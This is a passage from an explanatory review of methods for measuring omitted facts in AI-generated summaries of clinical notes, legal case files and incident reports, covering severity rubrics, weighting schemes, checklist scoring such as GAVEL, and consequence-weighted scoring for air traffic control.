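Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two models had a kappa of 0.177, which implies that chance would have produced about 59% agreement. The disagreement was also mostly in one direction, since one model graded 37 of the 52 details that the other graded supporting as critical.

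Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric that applies four tests in order:

1. If the note carried this error, would a competent doctor or the next reader plausibly do something different? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, as a missing allergy does? If so, the fact is critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
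4. Otherwise the fact is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one. In the rubric's examples, a drug allergy is critical, and living alone is supporting as long as no immediate action depends on it.

With the rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.662 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.73) on 683 details. The increase from 0.177 overstates the rubric's effect, because the researchers had also changed the graders and the details. In the original, harder comparison, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56. That is a fairer measure of the gain, which is still large.

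The rubric made the models' grades more severe as well as more consistent. One model graded 51% of 472 details as critical without the rubric and 64% with it. Counts of "critical omissions" made under different rubrics therefore measure different things.

Clinicians' grades are usually within one grade of the models'. The physician author regraded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching 14 and differing by one grade on the other six. But the physician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades. An independent clinician applied the rubric to 12 errors from the scribe census, matching nine grades and differing by one on the other three.

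A second exercise suggests that part of the disagreement is about context. The physician author reviewed 15 facts that a model had graded critical, and agreed on three at first and on eight after reading the model's reasons. One fact, that a patient had been coughing a lot, looks minor until the reader connects it with the findings in the calf and thinks of a clot in the lung. The first pass was quick, at under eight minutes for 24 facts, and the model's arguments may have swayed the physician on the second. On either count, these models probably call too many facts critical.

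Human raters also need common standards. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* had clinicians rate generated summaries and concluded that clearer, standardized criteria were needed to make their ratings more consistent.

### Grading by diagnosis, by risk and by harm

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) grades a fact's importance by its effect on a diagnosis. The method covers the part of a note that records the patient's history. GPT-4 reads the conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It also extracts the facts, finds those missing from the summary, and rates each one as critical, important or other for those diagnoses, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively.

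A second score protects facts that are the only clue to something. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis through the same underlying mechanism, and a fact in a group of n gets a score of 1/n. Fever, headache and chills might all indicate inflammation, so each would get 1/3, since a doctor could still infer the inflammation if one were missing. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact pointing to a *Listeria* infection, it gets 1. Each omitted fact f counts at its highest score, and the summary's total is the sum over all omitted facts:

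total = Σ max(i_f, u_f)

where i_f is the importance penalty and u_f is the fact's highest uniqueness score. In the paper's example, the summary for a tired and dizzy woman lacks five facts. Her low haemoglobin counts 1 and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. The other three, including a trip to Vermont, count 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8.

Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's judgements. They agreed with 80% of its decisions on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance ratings and could leave them unchanged, according to the paper's appendix. A strict reading of the rules would also give the lowest penalty for omitting an aspirin allergy, because the allergy makes no diagnosis more or less likely, even though it could decide the treatment.

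In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapt failure-mode analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a process can go wrong and scores each for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how easily someone would detect it. For example, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale from under 0.01% to over 5%, and gives the worst detectability score to failures with a more than 20% chance of going unnoticed. Bednarczyk and colleagues drew up 14 failure modes for clinical summaries, with a five-point scale for each of the three dimensions. Reviewers applied them to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written from the records of four patients at Geneva's university hospitals. By the second round, the reviewers had moderate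 to substantial agreement on which failures were present, and good agreement on severity and detectability.

Adding a detectability score is useful because an omission can be more dangerous than an equally severe commission if it is harder to notice. Suppose reviewers give both the missing allergy in summary A and the invented lung examination in summary B an occurrence score of 2. They score the allergy 5 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection, and the examination 3 and 2. Multiplying the three scores, as engineers traditionally do, gives 50 for the allergy and 12 for the examination. The exact ratio means little, because a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2. Four patients also provide little evidence. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* calls failure-mode analysis highly effective in radiation therapy but resource-intensive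 and heavily reliant on expert judgement.

Reviewers can also grade the harm from a whole summary instead of a single fact. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), physicians looked at pairs of summaries in which one was less complete or less correct. They rated how much harm the worse one could do in ordinary clinical use and how likely that harm was. Grading the whole summary accounts for losses that matter only in combination, but it doesn't show which missing fact was responsible.

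### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose the chest-pain patient's record now contains 20 facts, and two new summaries each omit two of them. Summary D omits his aspirin allergy, which is critical, and his preference for morning appointments, which is peripheral. Summary E omits the facts that he lives alone and works in a library, both supporting. An unweighted count scores the summaries equally because each omits 10% of the facts, but most doctors about to treat him would much prefer E.

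| Weights (critical / supporting / peripheral) | Loss in D | Loss in E | Worse summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 / 2 / 1 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | D, narrowly |
| 10 / 2 / 1 | 11 | 4 | D, clearly |
| 1 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | E |

D scores worse only if the critical and peripheral weights together exceed twice the supporting weight. The third row uses MED-OMIT's penalties, and raising the middle penalty from 0.5 to 0.6 would reverse that row's result. No experiment has shown that omitting an allergy is two or ten times as bad as omitting a social detail, so an evaluator who publishes only a weighted total hides a value judgement in it.

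The grades can also depend on the reader. For the nurse deciding whether the man can go home, the fact that he lives alone is critical. Under the steep 10 / 2 / 1 weights, E then loses 12 points and D still loses 11.

An evaluator can avoid assigning weights by comparing the number of critical losses first and using supporting losses only to break ties. This ranks D below E for the treating doctor, whatever the exact weight of a lost allergy. But it makes the ranking depend heavily on the boundary between critical and supporting, where the physician author and the models disagreed most. Reporting the number of losses at each grade, with the rubric, lets readers apply their own priorities.

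Weights may matter less when scores are averaged over many summaries. Schumacher and colleagues scored eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 118 conversations. GPT-4 omitted 3.72 facts per summary, with a total weight of 2.41, and Llama 2 omitted 9.82, with a total weight of 6.45. The average weight per omission was about 0.65 for both, and close to that for the other six models. Ranking the eight by total weight gives the same order as ranking them by number of omissions. Either the weaker models omitted important and unimportant facts in about the same proportions as the stronger ones, or the weights are too coarse to show a difference.

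### Testing whether a decision changes

Grades and weights are predictions about the effect of omitting a fact. A more direct test is to give one reader the full record and another the summary, then check whether they reach the same decision.

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large American companies. The readers were two language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged from each text whether the company's outlook was negative, neutral or positive. The researchers averaged three readings per text and counted a flip when the most likely answer changed.

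A model can change its answer when it rereads the same document, so the researchers first measured how often this happened with the full text. The answer flipped for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. When the models instead read summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, at about 4% of the original length, the rates were 31.5% and 24.9%. Without the rereading rates for comparison, all of those flips would have seemed to be caused by the summaries.

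The design can also show which lost facts matter. Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in each document into headline results, context such as caveats and comparisons, and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When a filing's summary had flipped the decision, they added the missing context back and had the model read the summary again. This restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the recovery. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, where context restored the decision in 33% of cases and the other facts did so in 19% to 27%.

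Schumacher and colleagues explored a similar test in medicine, comparing the diagnoses a model draws from the conversation with those it draws from the summary. A full clinical version would need one group of doctors to read the summary and two to read the full record, with the second record group showing how often doctors disagree even when they read the same text. The researchers would also need to ask what the doctors would prescribe. Doctors who read summary A might diagnose a heart attack just as often as those who read the nurse's note, so a question about diagnosis alone would not reveal the missing allergy.

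## Scoring summaries of legal documents with checklists

Evaluators can write one checklist and use it for every lawsuit, because all lawsuits have parties, a filing date and a request to the court, and many have rulings, appeals or a settlement. Medical consultations have less in common, so evaluators have to write a new fact sheet for each one.

### What a lawyer needs from a case summary

As Ruan, Nair and colleagues explain in *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a summary for lawyers has to identify the cause of action (the legal route the plaintiff uses to sue), the law behind the claim and the remedy sought. Lawyers also need to know how the case ended and what each side must now do.

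Leaving a short clause out of a summary can change what a reader concludes. Suppose a county jail agrees to check the blood sugar of every detainee with diabetes once a day, except during lockdowns. Someone who reads a summary that omits the exception will think the jail broke the agreement each time it skipped a check during a lockdown.

A summary that states only that the parties "reached an agreement" also omits the agreement's legal form, which affects how the detainees can enforce it. Under a consent decree, the court keeps jurisdiction and can punish disobedience as contempt, according to vLex's *Consent Decree*. If the agreement is a private settlement over which the court did not keep jurisdiction, the detainees would usually have to sue again to enforce it.

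Lawyers need the court's reasons as well as its decision. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of Korean court work, includes summaries from which the researchers removed legally necessary material. In one case, the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party had lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted a summary that gave this result but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's rebuttal of the lower court. GPT-5.4, the best of the 13 models overall, scored 0.93 on the benchmark's hallucination items but only 0.53 on its omission items. Guessing would score about 0.5 if true and false answers were equally common.

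In criminal cases, a summary can affect whether someone faces trial. Police in England and Wales write a case summary before the decision to charge a suspect, and it becomes the basis of the prosecution if the suspect pleads guilty. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) point out that an omission could make a case look stronger or weaker than it is, and could distort a defence lawyer's advice on whether to plead guilty. They worked out these scenarios from the legal process and did not observe them in actual cases.

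### How GAVEL scores a summary

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) tested language models on 100 American civil rights cases from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website that publishes court documents alongside summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each summary. The researchers chose mostly recent cases, 83 of them filed in 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. They took 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The longest files run to nearly 400,000 words.

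The checklist has 26 items in nine groups. Dou and colleagues adapted it from one that Ruan and colleagues had built with legal experts, who spent more than ten hours on it. Agreed terms count as decrees if the court entered them as an order, even if the parties negotiated them, and as settlements otherwise. A separate item records whether the court kept the power to enforce a settlement.

A language model first extracts the values for each checklist item from the generated summary and from the expert's reference summary. A model then compares the two lists of values. For an item with a single value, such as the filing date, it gives 1 point if the values are equal, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 otherwise. For an item with several values, such as court rulings, it pairs up the values that match.

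Here is the calculation for an invented case about the jail, using only five items.

| Item | Expert summary | Generated summary | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 3 March 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 1 |
| Class action or individual | Class action for detainees with diabetes | Class action | 0.5 |
| Remedy sought | Court order; damages | Court order; damages | 2 |
| Court rulings | Motion to dismiss denied; class certified; preliminary injunction granted | Motion to dismiss denied; preliminary injunction granted; summary judgment denied | 2 |
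| Settlement terms | Daily blood sugar checks; no checks during lockdowns; one more nurse; agreement posted in every unit | Daily blood sugar checks; agreement posted in every unit | 2 |

The generated summary earns 7.5 points. It contains 9 values, so its precision is 7.5/9, or 83%. The expert summary contains 11, so recall is 7.5/11, or 68%. Omissions lower recall, and false or additional values lower precision. The final score, F1, combines the two:

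F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75

Ruan and colleagues had used an all-or-nothing rule, which counted an item towards recall only if the generated summary conveyed everything the reference said about it, and towards precision only if the reference supported everything the generated summary said about it. Under that rule, the jail summary has a recall of 2/5, a precision of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.53. The best of their 11 models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, scored 16.5 out of 100 on legal cases, while the best model in GAVEL scored 59.1. Some of that gap comes from GAVEL's partial credit, though the models and cases also differ.

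### What a checklist score does not show

GAVEL gives every value the same weight. The jail summary left out the lockdown exception, but it would still have scored 0.75 if it had kept the exception and dropped the line about posting the agreement. A lawyer would find that version far more useful. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues report the same worry in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, which draws on a November 2025 workshop on police use of language models. One participant said that the missing 5% of a 95% accurate transcript could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". Grading omissions by severity would help.

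The score also depends on how the extracting model divides up the text. That model might record "daily checks except during lockdowns" as one value instead of two. If the comparing model accepts "daily checks" as a match, the summary's score rises to 0.79 even though the summary omits the exception. If the comparing model rejects the match, the score falls to 0.68.

Dou and colleagues found facts that the checklist doesn't cover in 78% of the expert summaries, with an average of 6.8 per summary. One example is the statement that a case is closed, which a lawyer would want to know. GAVEL scores these residual facts separately, and the best model on this part, GPT-4.1, scored only 17.3 out of 100. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 devoted more of their text to facts outside the checklist than the experts did, but mostly included different facts from the experts.

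The expert summary can also be out of date. In one case, a Palestinian woman challenged her detention by the immigration authorities. The expert's account stops on 1 July 2025, when the district judge had not yet ruled on a recommendation to release her. GPT-5's summary adds that on 16 July the judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge. A comparison with the expert summary would treat this ruling as an error because the expert's list of rulings doesn't include it.

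Finally, the extraction is imperfect. When people extracted the values from the ten longest expert summaries in a set of 40, agreement between their lists was 83.6 on the same 100-point scale. The best open model scored 69.2 against the human lists for all 40 summaries. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that a summary conveyed 59% of what it should have, and gaps of a point or two between models mean little.

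### Which items the models lost

Dou and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2025, with prompts that defined the checklist items and so specified what to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3. Precision exceeded recall by about ten points or more in ten of the models, which suggests that omission was their main problem. In the other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall was slightly higher than precision.

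Longer files led to more omissions. From the shortest cases to the longest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 63.6 to 47.9, while its precision rose from 63.4 to 68.1. Its summaries grew only from 405 to 560 words on average, while the experts' grew from 470 to 1,339, so its summaries had much less room for the facts of a long case. But a longer summary doesn't always cover more. On the shortest cases, GPT-5 averaged 960 words per summary, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 405, and had a slightly lower recall of 62.6.

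Results also varied widely between groups of items. The table gives the average matching scores of the five best models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much recall improved when a model read the file in pieces.

| Group | Examples | Matching score | Recall gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case information | Filing date, parties | Above 0.6 | 13.9 |
| Legal foundation | Cause of action, remedy sought | Above 0.6 | 25.3 |
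| Judge | Name | Above 0.6 | 20.1 |
| Filings and proceedings | Rulings, appeals | About 0.4–0.5 | 26.4 |
| Decrees | Terms and duration of court orders | About 0.4–0.5 | 30.4 |
| Context | Events and evidence behind the claims | About 0.4–0.5 | 34.6 |
| Related cases | Cases joined to this one | Below 0.2 | 45.9 |
| Settlements | Terms, enforcement | Below 0.2 | 36.6 |
| Monitoring | Court-appointed monitor's reports | Below 0.2 | 20.9 |

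The models did worst on the rarest items. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms and 15 had monitoring information, because many of the lawsuits were still under way. With so few cases, the scores for these two groups are rough.

Models may score lower on the rare items because they overlook whatever is unusual, but these items also tend to appear near the end of the file and get fewer mentions than the names of the parties, which recur throughout. Many rare items also have several values, which makes them harder to match in full. Any of these differences could lower the score, and GAVEL wasn't designed to separate them.

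The longest case files exceeded some models' limits, so the researchers trimmed the end of each document to make them fit. This affected the two Claude models among the top five, which could take only 200,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a million tokens and was not affected, yet it scored no higher than 0.12 on its three worst settlement items.

### Reading the file in pieces

To find out whether models could recover the missing facts, Dou and colleagues split the documents into chunks of 16,000 tokens. A model read the chunks in chronological order and updated the checklist after each one, working on one item at a time. Recall was on average 28.2 points higher than in the summaries of the five best models, a relative gain of about 60%. It improved most for related cases and settlements, but less for monitoring than for the legal foundation, so rarer items didn't always gain more.

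The files evidently contained many of the facts that the summaries lacked, but this doesn't prove that the models had failed to detect them. The chunk method fills in a checklist instead of writing a summary, so it doesn't have to keep the text short or choose which facts to include. Some of the gain may come from removing those constraints.

Reading in chunks also produced many entries that the expert summaries didn't support, and a wrong entry from one chunk tended to stay in as the model read later chunks. On 40 cases with long expert summaries, the best chunk method had an F1 of 38.8, despite its very high recall. GPT-4.1 reached 46.9 by reading the whole file at once for each item. An agent that searched the file for each item separately, using the small open model Qwen3 30B-A3B, reached 43.5 with 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1. Some of the unsupported entries may be true facts that the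 experts left out, so these scores probably understate the accuracy of all three methods.

The chunk method's false entries may be acceptable to a reviewer looking for omissions, because a false entry is easier to catch than a missing fact.

### Missing arguments in court opinions

A checklist works well for dates and terms but less well for a court's reasoning, which differs from case to case. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) measured how much of that reasoning summaries keep. They used 1,049 Canadian legal opinions in which annotators had marked the sentences that state an issue, a reason or a conclusion. These sentences make up less than 8% of the opinions but about two-thirds of the human-written summaries.

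GPT-4o split each argument that belonged in the summary into separate facts. A model judge then marked every fact as covered, missing or misstated. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average of the argument scores.

Eight open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, wrote summaries of the same length as the human ones.

| Judge and opinions | Facts missing | Facts misstated |
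|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, all 1,049 | 28–47% | 3–6% |
| GPT-4o, a subset of 100 | 36–56% | 2–5% |

The choice of judge changed the rates, but missing facts far outnumbered misstated ones either way. These figures don't compare omission with hallucination in general, because ARC checks only the facts that should be in the summary and would not count an invented ruling as an error. The models are also small and date from 2024, and larger ones may drop fewer facts.

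ARC offers some evidence on whether position explains the losses in GAVEL. Summaries covered less of the important arguments when those arguments appeared later in an opinion, but the correlations across the full set were only −0.14 to −0.21, so position would account for at most about 5% of the variation in coverage. The Canadian opinions average about 4,400 words, and position could matter more in a case file a hundred times as long.

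The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, and this remained true when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length and position. A reader of such a summary may learn who won but not why, as in the Korean mortgage case.

### Summaries written for one side

Lawyers often want a summary that serves their client. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tested how a model's assigned legal role affects which facts it includes in a summary. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. The prompt assigned the role of judge, prosecutor, defence attorney or attorney for one of the parties, depending on the type of case. Another prompt assigned no role.

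Summaries written for the defence or the parties' attorneys included fewer of the court's facts than those written for a judge or with no role specified. The o1 summaries for these advocates were also longer, at about 700 words compared with 340 to 400 for the others. The advocates' prompts asked for arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of likely counterarguments, which took up space.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models selected content that favoured the assigned role, but their automated measure only weakly supports this. The measure is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable facts included, so a positive result means a tilt towards the client. For the defence summaries, the difference was 0.012 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.041 with a DeepSeek model. Summaries written without an assigned role tilted slightly more towards the defence, at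 0.047 and 0.048. Changing which models performed each step shifted the results by more than these gaps.

Human raters saw a much stronger effect. Three people with Swiss legal training assessed summaries of ten decisions and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The sample is small, and the raters agreed only moderately on criminal cases and less on private ones. The raters may also have been responding to the arguments the prompts requested, since a summary can favour one side through wording and emphasis even when it includes the same facts.

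## Measuring losses in summaries of incident reports

Staff write incident reports so that their organization can learn why something went wrong and prevent it from happening again. The event itself is often the least useful part of the report. A hospital can do little with the fact that a nurse gave the wrong drug unless it also knows that the two drugs had similar names and sat on the same shelf. A safety analyst needs the sequence of events, the factors that made the event more likely or more serious, and the safeguards that failed.

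Nobody is harmed in a near miss, so its severity depends on what could have happened and what prevented it. "No injuries" is a true summary of both an error that a routine check caught and one that would have killed someone if a passer-by hadn't shouted.

### Tests of actual summaries

Very few published studies test summaries of incident reports. Those that do rely on analysts' preferences, overall ratings or text similarity, and none scores a summary against a fact sheet. Summaries of rail and nuclear reports appear to be untested.

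The most detailed evidence comes from computer security. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, summarized 50 real incidents at Google, such as malware infections and exposed passwords. Fifteen of the study's 18 security analysts read the incident files and compared each model summary with one a colleague had written at the time, with the two labelled only A and B. They preferred the human-written summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and explained each choice.

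| Reason | Cited against the model's summary | Cited in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Concision | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

According to the study's abstract, the summaries omit critical details in 35% of cases. This figure is the share of comparisons in which an analyst complained of missing details, and each summary appeared in about four comparisons. Analysts praised the completeness of the model's summaries more often than they criticized it, so accuracy was the bigger reason for preferring the human-written ones.

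Malware was the exception, with complaints about completeness in 26 of 42 comparisons (62%). The prompt limited summaries to two or three sentences and told the model to avoid technical words and dates. These instructions may have led the model to leave out details that show how far an infection had spread.

Some losses concerned severity. One summary left out that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key. Another implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran. In fact, the first stage had run, and the software had stopped only the second. An analyst reading that summary would think a safeguard had worked when it had partly failed.

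Analysts also edited 75 of the model's drafts and reported adding at least a little detail to 54 of them. Two other analysts preferred the edited versions to the original human-written summaries in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the editors may have had more time than staff dealing with a live incident.

Radiation oncology provides more ratings but less detail about omissions, because an overall score doesn't show whether a summary kept the contributing factors. In a study published in May 2026, experts from two academic cancer centers made 600 evaluations of summaries and category tags that locally run models had produced from incident reports. Between the first and second rounds, the average summary score rose from 3.34 to 4.20 out of 5 at one center and from 3.61 to 4.02 at the other, where the change was not statistically significant. The developers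 had switched to larger models, rewritten the prompts and added a retrieval system between rounds, so the scores can't show which change helped. Agreement between the experts was also below the usual threshold for reliability.

In aviation, researchers have used NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose analysts write a short synopsis of each report. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023) had GPT-3.5 write synopses of 9,984 reports and compared them with the analysts' versions, mainly by computing text similarity. Basil's *Large Language Models for Aviation Safety* trained two small models from 2020, T5-Base and BART, on such synopses and then tested them the same way.

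One of Basil's examples shows that a synopsis can score high for similarity while omitting the cause of an incident. A crew lost their flight instruments during the climb because they had not properly aligned the navigation units, which the captain attributed to distractions and fatigue. Both models' synopses included the lost instruments but left out the misalignment, the distractions and the fatigue. They still scored 0.79 for similarity, well above the models' averages of 0.61 and 0.60. The models processed only the first 256 tokens of each report, so their input may not have included the explanation.

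Annevirta and Saarenpää (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Patient Safety Incident Reporting in Finland*, tested a related task, in which GPT-4o drafted incident reports from the medical records of 21 patients. A single doctor rated the drafts, and completeness received the lowest average score, 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.86 for correctness.

### Extraction and classification are easier tasks

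Most research on incident reports tests tasks other than summarization. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) lists what researchers have done with accident reports. The list includes extracting causes, finding similar incidents and classifying root causes, but not summarization. Other work from 2026 covers diagnosing human error in nuclear plants (*G-SHARE*) and extracting information from construction and aviation reports (*ConstructCIE* and *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*).

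In classification, a model can correctly assign a report to a category such as "medication error" while losing everything that makes the incident instructive. An extraction prompt specifies the kind of fact to look for, so a model that can extract a contributing factor on request might still leave it out of a summary.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula (2025) used Gemma-2, a small open model, to extract events, causes and contributing factors from 10,063 Swiss hospital reports. One researcher checked the results for 100 reports, and the other reviewed 20 of those.

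| Extracted item | Correct | Incorrect | Supplied although the report gave none | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Cause | 84 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Contributing factors | 72 | 17 | 9 | 2 |

The abstract gives 92% for events. Contributing factors were the hardest to extract, but only two of the 28 failures were incomplete answers, and the rest were wrong or invented. For a report about a patient who received the wrong oxycodone product, the model listed the lack of a double-check system as a factor, although the report didn't mention one.

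Gemma-2 could also keep the facts but confuse their roles. In another report, a patient with reduced kidney function received a painkiller that can damage the kidneys, and developed kidney failure. The model recorded the kidney failure as the event, the drug as its cause and the earlier kidney problem as a contributing factor, so an analyst counting prescribing errors would miss this case.

Human behaviour seems especially difficult to capture. GPT-3.5 assigned 11 of 12 human-factor categories to the aviation reports less often than NASA's analysts did. When it disagreed with them, it most often assigned no category. Analysts also disagree with one another about these categories, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong each time. Saunders, Hu and Li (2024), in *The process of training ChatGPT using HFACS to analyse aviation accident reports*, also found that ChatGPT tended to misclassify causes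 involving behaviour and decisions. *Is LLM a reliable risk detector?* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 573 medical incident reports. The best models accurately extracted more than half of the risk factors.

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on identifying the causes of 19 incidents. The models found between 69% and 80% of the causes that an expert panel had listed. But they had only the narrative, which may not have included all of the panel's causes, so a missed cause isn't necessarily an omission. In one case nothing had gone wrong, but three models still supplied causes, while the fourth declined to produce an analysis.

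### Which clinical findings may not carry over

Omissions were usually the most common error in clinical notes, but the incident studies don't show the same pattern. Google's analysts complained about accuracy more often than completeness, and Gemma-2 mostly gave wrong or invented factors. Models may be filling gaps in reports that describe a failure without explaining it. The prompts may also be a cause, since asking for contributing factors encourages a model to name some. Evaluators of incident summaries should therefore look for invented explanations as carefully as for missing ones.

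The severity rubric for clinical notes also needs adapting, because it is based on what a doctor or the next reader would do differently. After a near miss, there may be no patient to treat, and the reader has to decide whether to change a procedure.

Safety analysts also look for patterns across many reports. *Intelligent Multi-Document Summarisation for Extracting Insights on Racial Inequalities* (Cosma, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) covers maternity investigations in England, and AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026) describes a project in which several Swedish regions are analyzing incident reports together. Suppose 60 of 1,000 reports mention the same faulty alarm, and summaries keep this detail a quarter of the time. Each summary might seem acceptable by itself, but an analyst reading them would see 15 mentions instead of 60 and could easily overlook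 the problem.

### A scoring sheet for incident summaries

Here is an invented near-miss report from a railway:

> At 02:10, two workers stepped onto Track 4, believing it was closed. The signaller had closed Track 3 because the work plan used an old track number. The only lookout was covering a second site. The team's train alarm did not sound, possibly because of a flat battery. A driver noticed a lamp and stopped 30 metres short. No one was injured.

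And here is a summary of it:

> Two track workers were on an open line when a train approached. Their alarm had a flat battery. The driver stopped in time and there were no injuries.

The sheet below gives 2 points for a full account, 1 for a partial account and 0 if the information is absent or wrong.

| Line | What the report establishes | What the summary conveys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Workers on an open line as a train approached | The same | 2 |
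| Sequence | Old number in plan, wrong track closed, workers enter, alarm silent, driver brakes | Only the last steps | 1 |
| Contributing factors | Old track number; one lookout for two sites | Nothing | 0 |
| Failed safeguards | Track closure, lookout, alarm | Alarm; an open line, without the failed closure | 1 |
| Actual harm | None | None | 2 |
| Potential harm | Two deaths, avoided by 30 metres | "Stopped in time" | 1 |
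| Uncertainty | Battery possibly flat | Battery flat | 0 |

The summary scores 7 out of 14, with full marks only for the event and the actual harm. A manager who relied on it might order new batteries but leave the wrong track number in the plan.

The evaluator should fill in the second column before reading the summary. If the report gives no information for a line, that line doesn't count towards the total, and anything the summary supplies there is a commission. Such gaps will be common in incident reports. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites an analysis of about 2,900 American reports that found major inconsistencies in reporting.

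Evaluators can use existing lists of causes to fill in the contributing factors. *ConstructCIE* sorts causes of construction accidents into seven groups, one of which covers managerial failures such as leaving a foreseeable hazard out of the plan. That group would remind an evaluator to look beyond what the two track workers did. Nobody has tested whether two analysts would fill in the railway sheet the same way.

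### Weighting errors by consequence in air traffic control

The sheet's total gives a lost contributing factor no more weight than a lost headline. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) address this problem for air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. They tested how well eight models recover the details of 500 real radio exchanges. These exchanges are much shorter than incident reports, and the task involved no summarizing. Ratings by 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India informed the weight of each detail. An altitude or an aircraft's call sign has a weight of 1, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has a weight of 0.5, and a controller's name has a weight of 0.2.

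A weighted average still lets many small successes make up for one dangerous error. Chang and colleagues therefore use a geometric score:

score = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight of detail i, mᵢ is 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001. For a single instruction, the geometric score is almost exactly ε raised to the power of the missed share of the weight. In the paper's example, a model changes "descend flight level 240" to 250, a difference of 1,000 feet. The weighted average is 0.68, so the missed share is 0.32 and the geometric score is about 0.02. Naming the wrong controller gives a weighted average of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39.

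The formula makes the penalty steeper, but it doesn't change which of two single instructions scores worse. The steepness also depends on ε. If ε were 0.01, the altitude error would score 0.23. Chang and colleagues report that the main model rankings remain stable when such choices are varied.

| Model, without examples in the prompt | F1, equal weights | Same details, weighted | Geometric score |
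|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.768 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.699 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.690 | 0.338 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.343 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.573 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.330 | 0.076–0.109 |

(Qwen3-8B scores 0.076 when all details count together and 0.109 when the score groups them by instruction. The other rows use the second method.)

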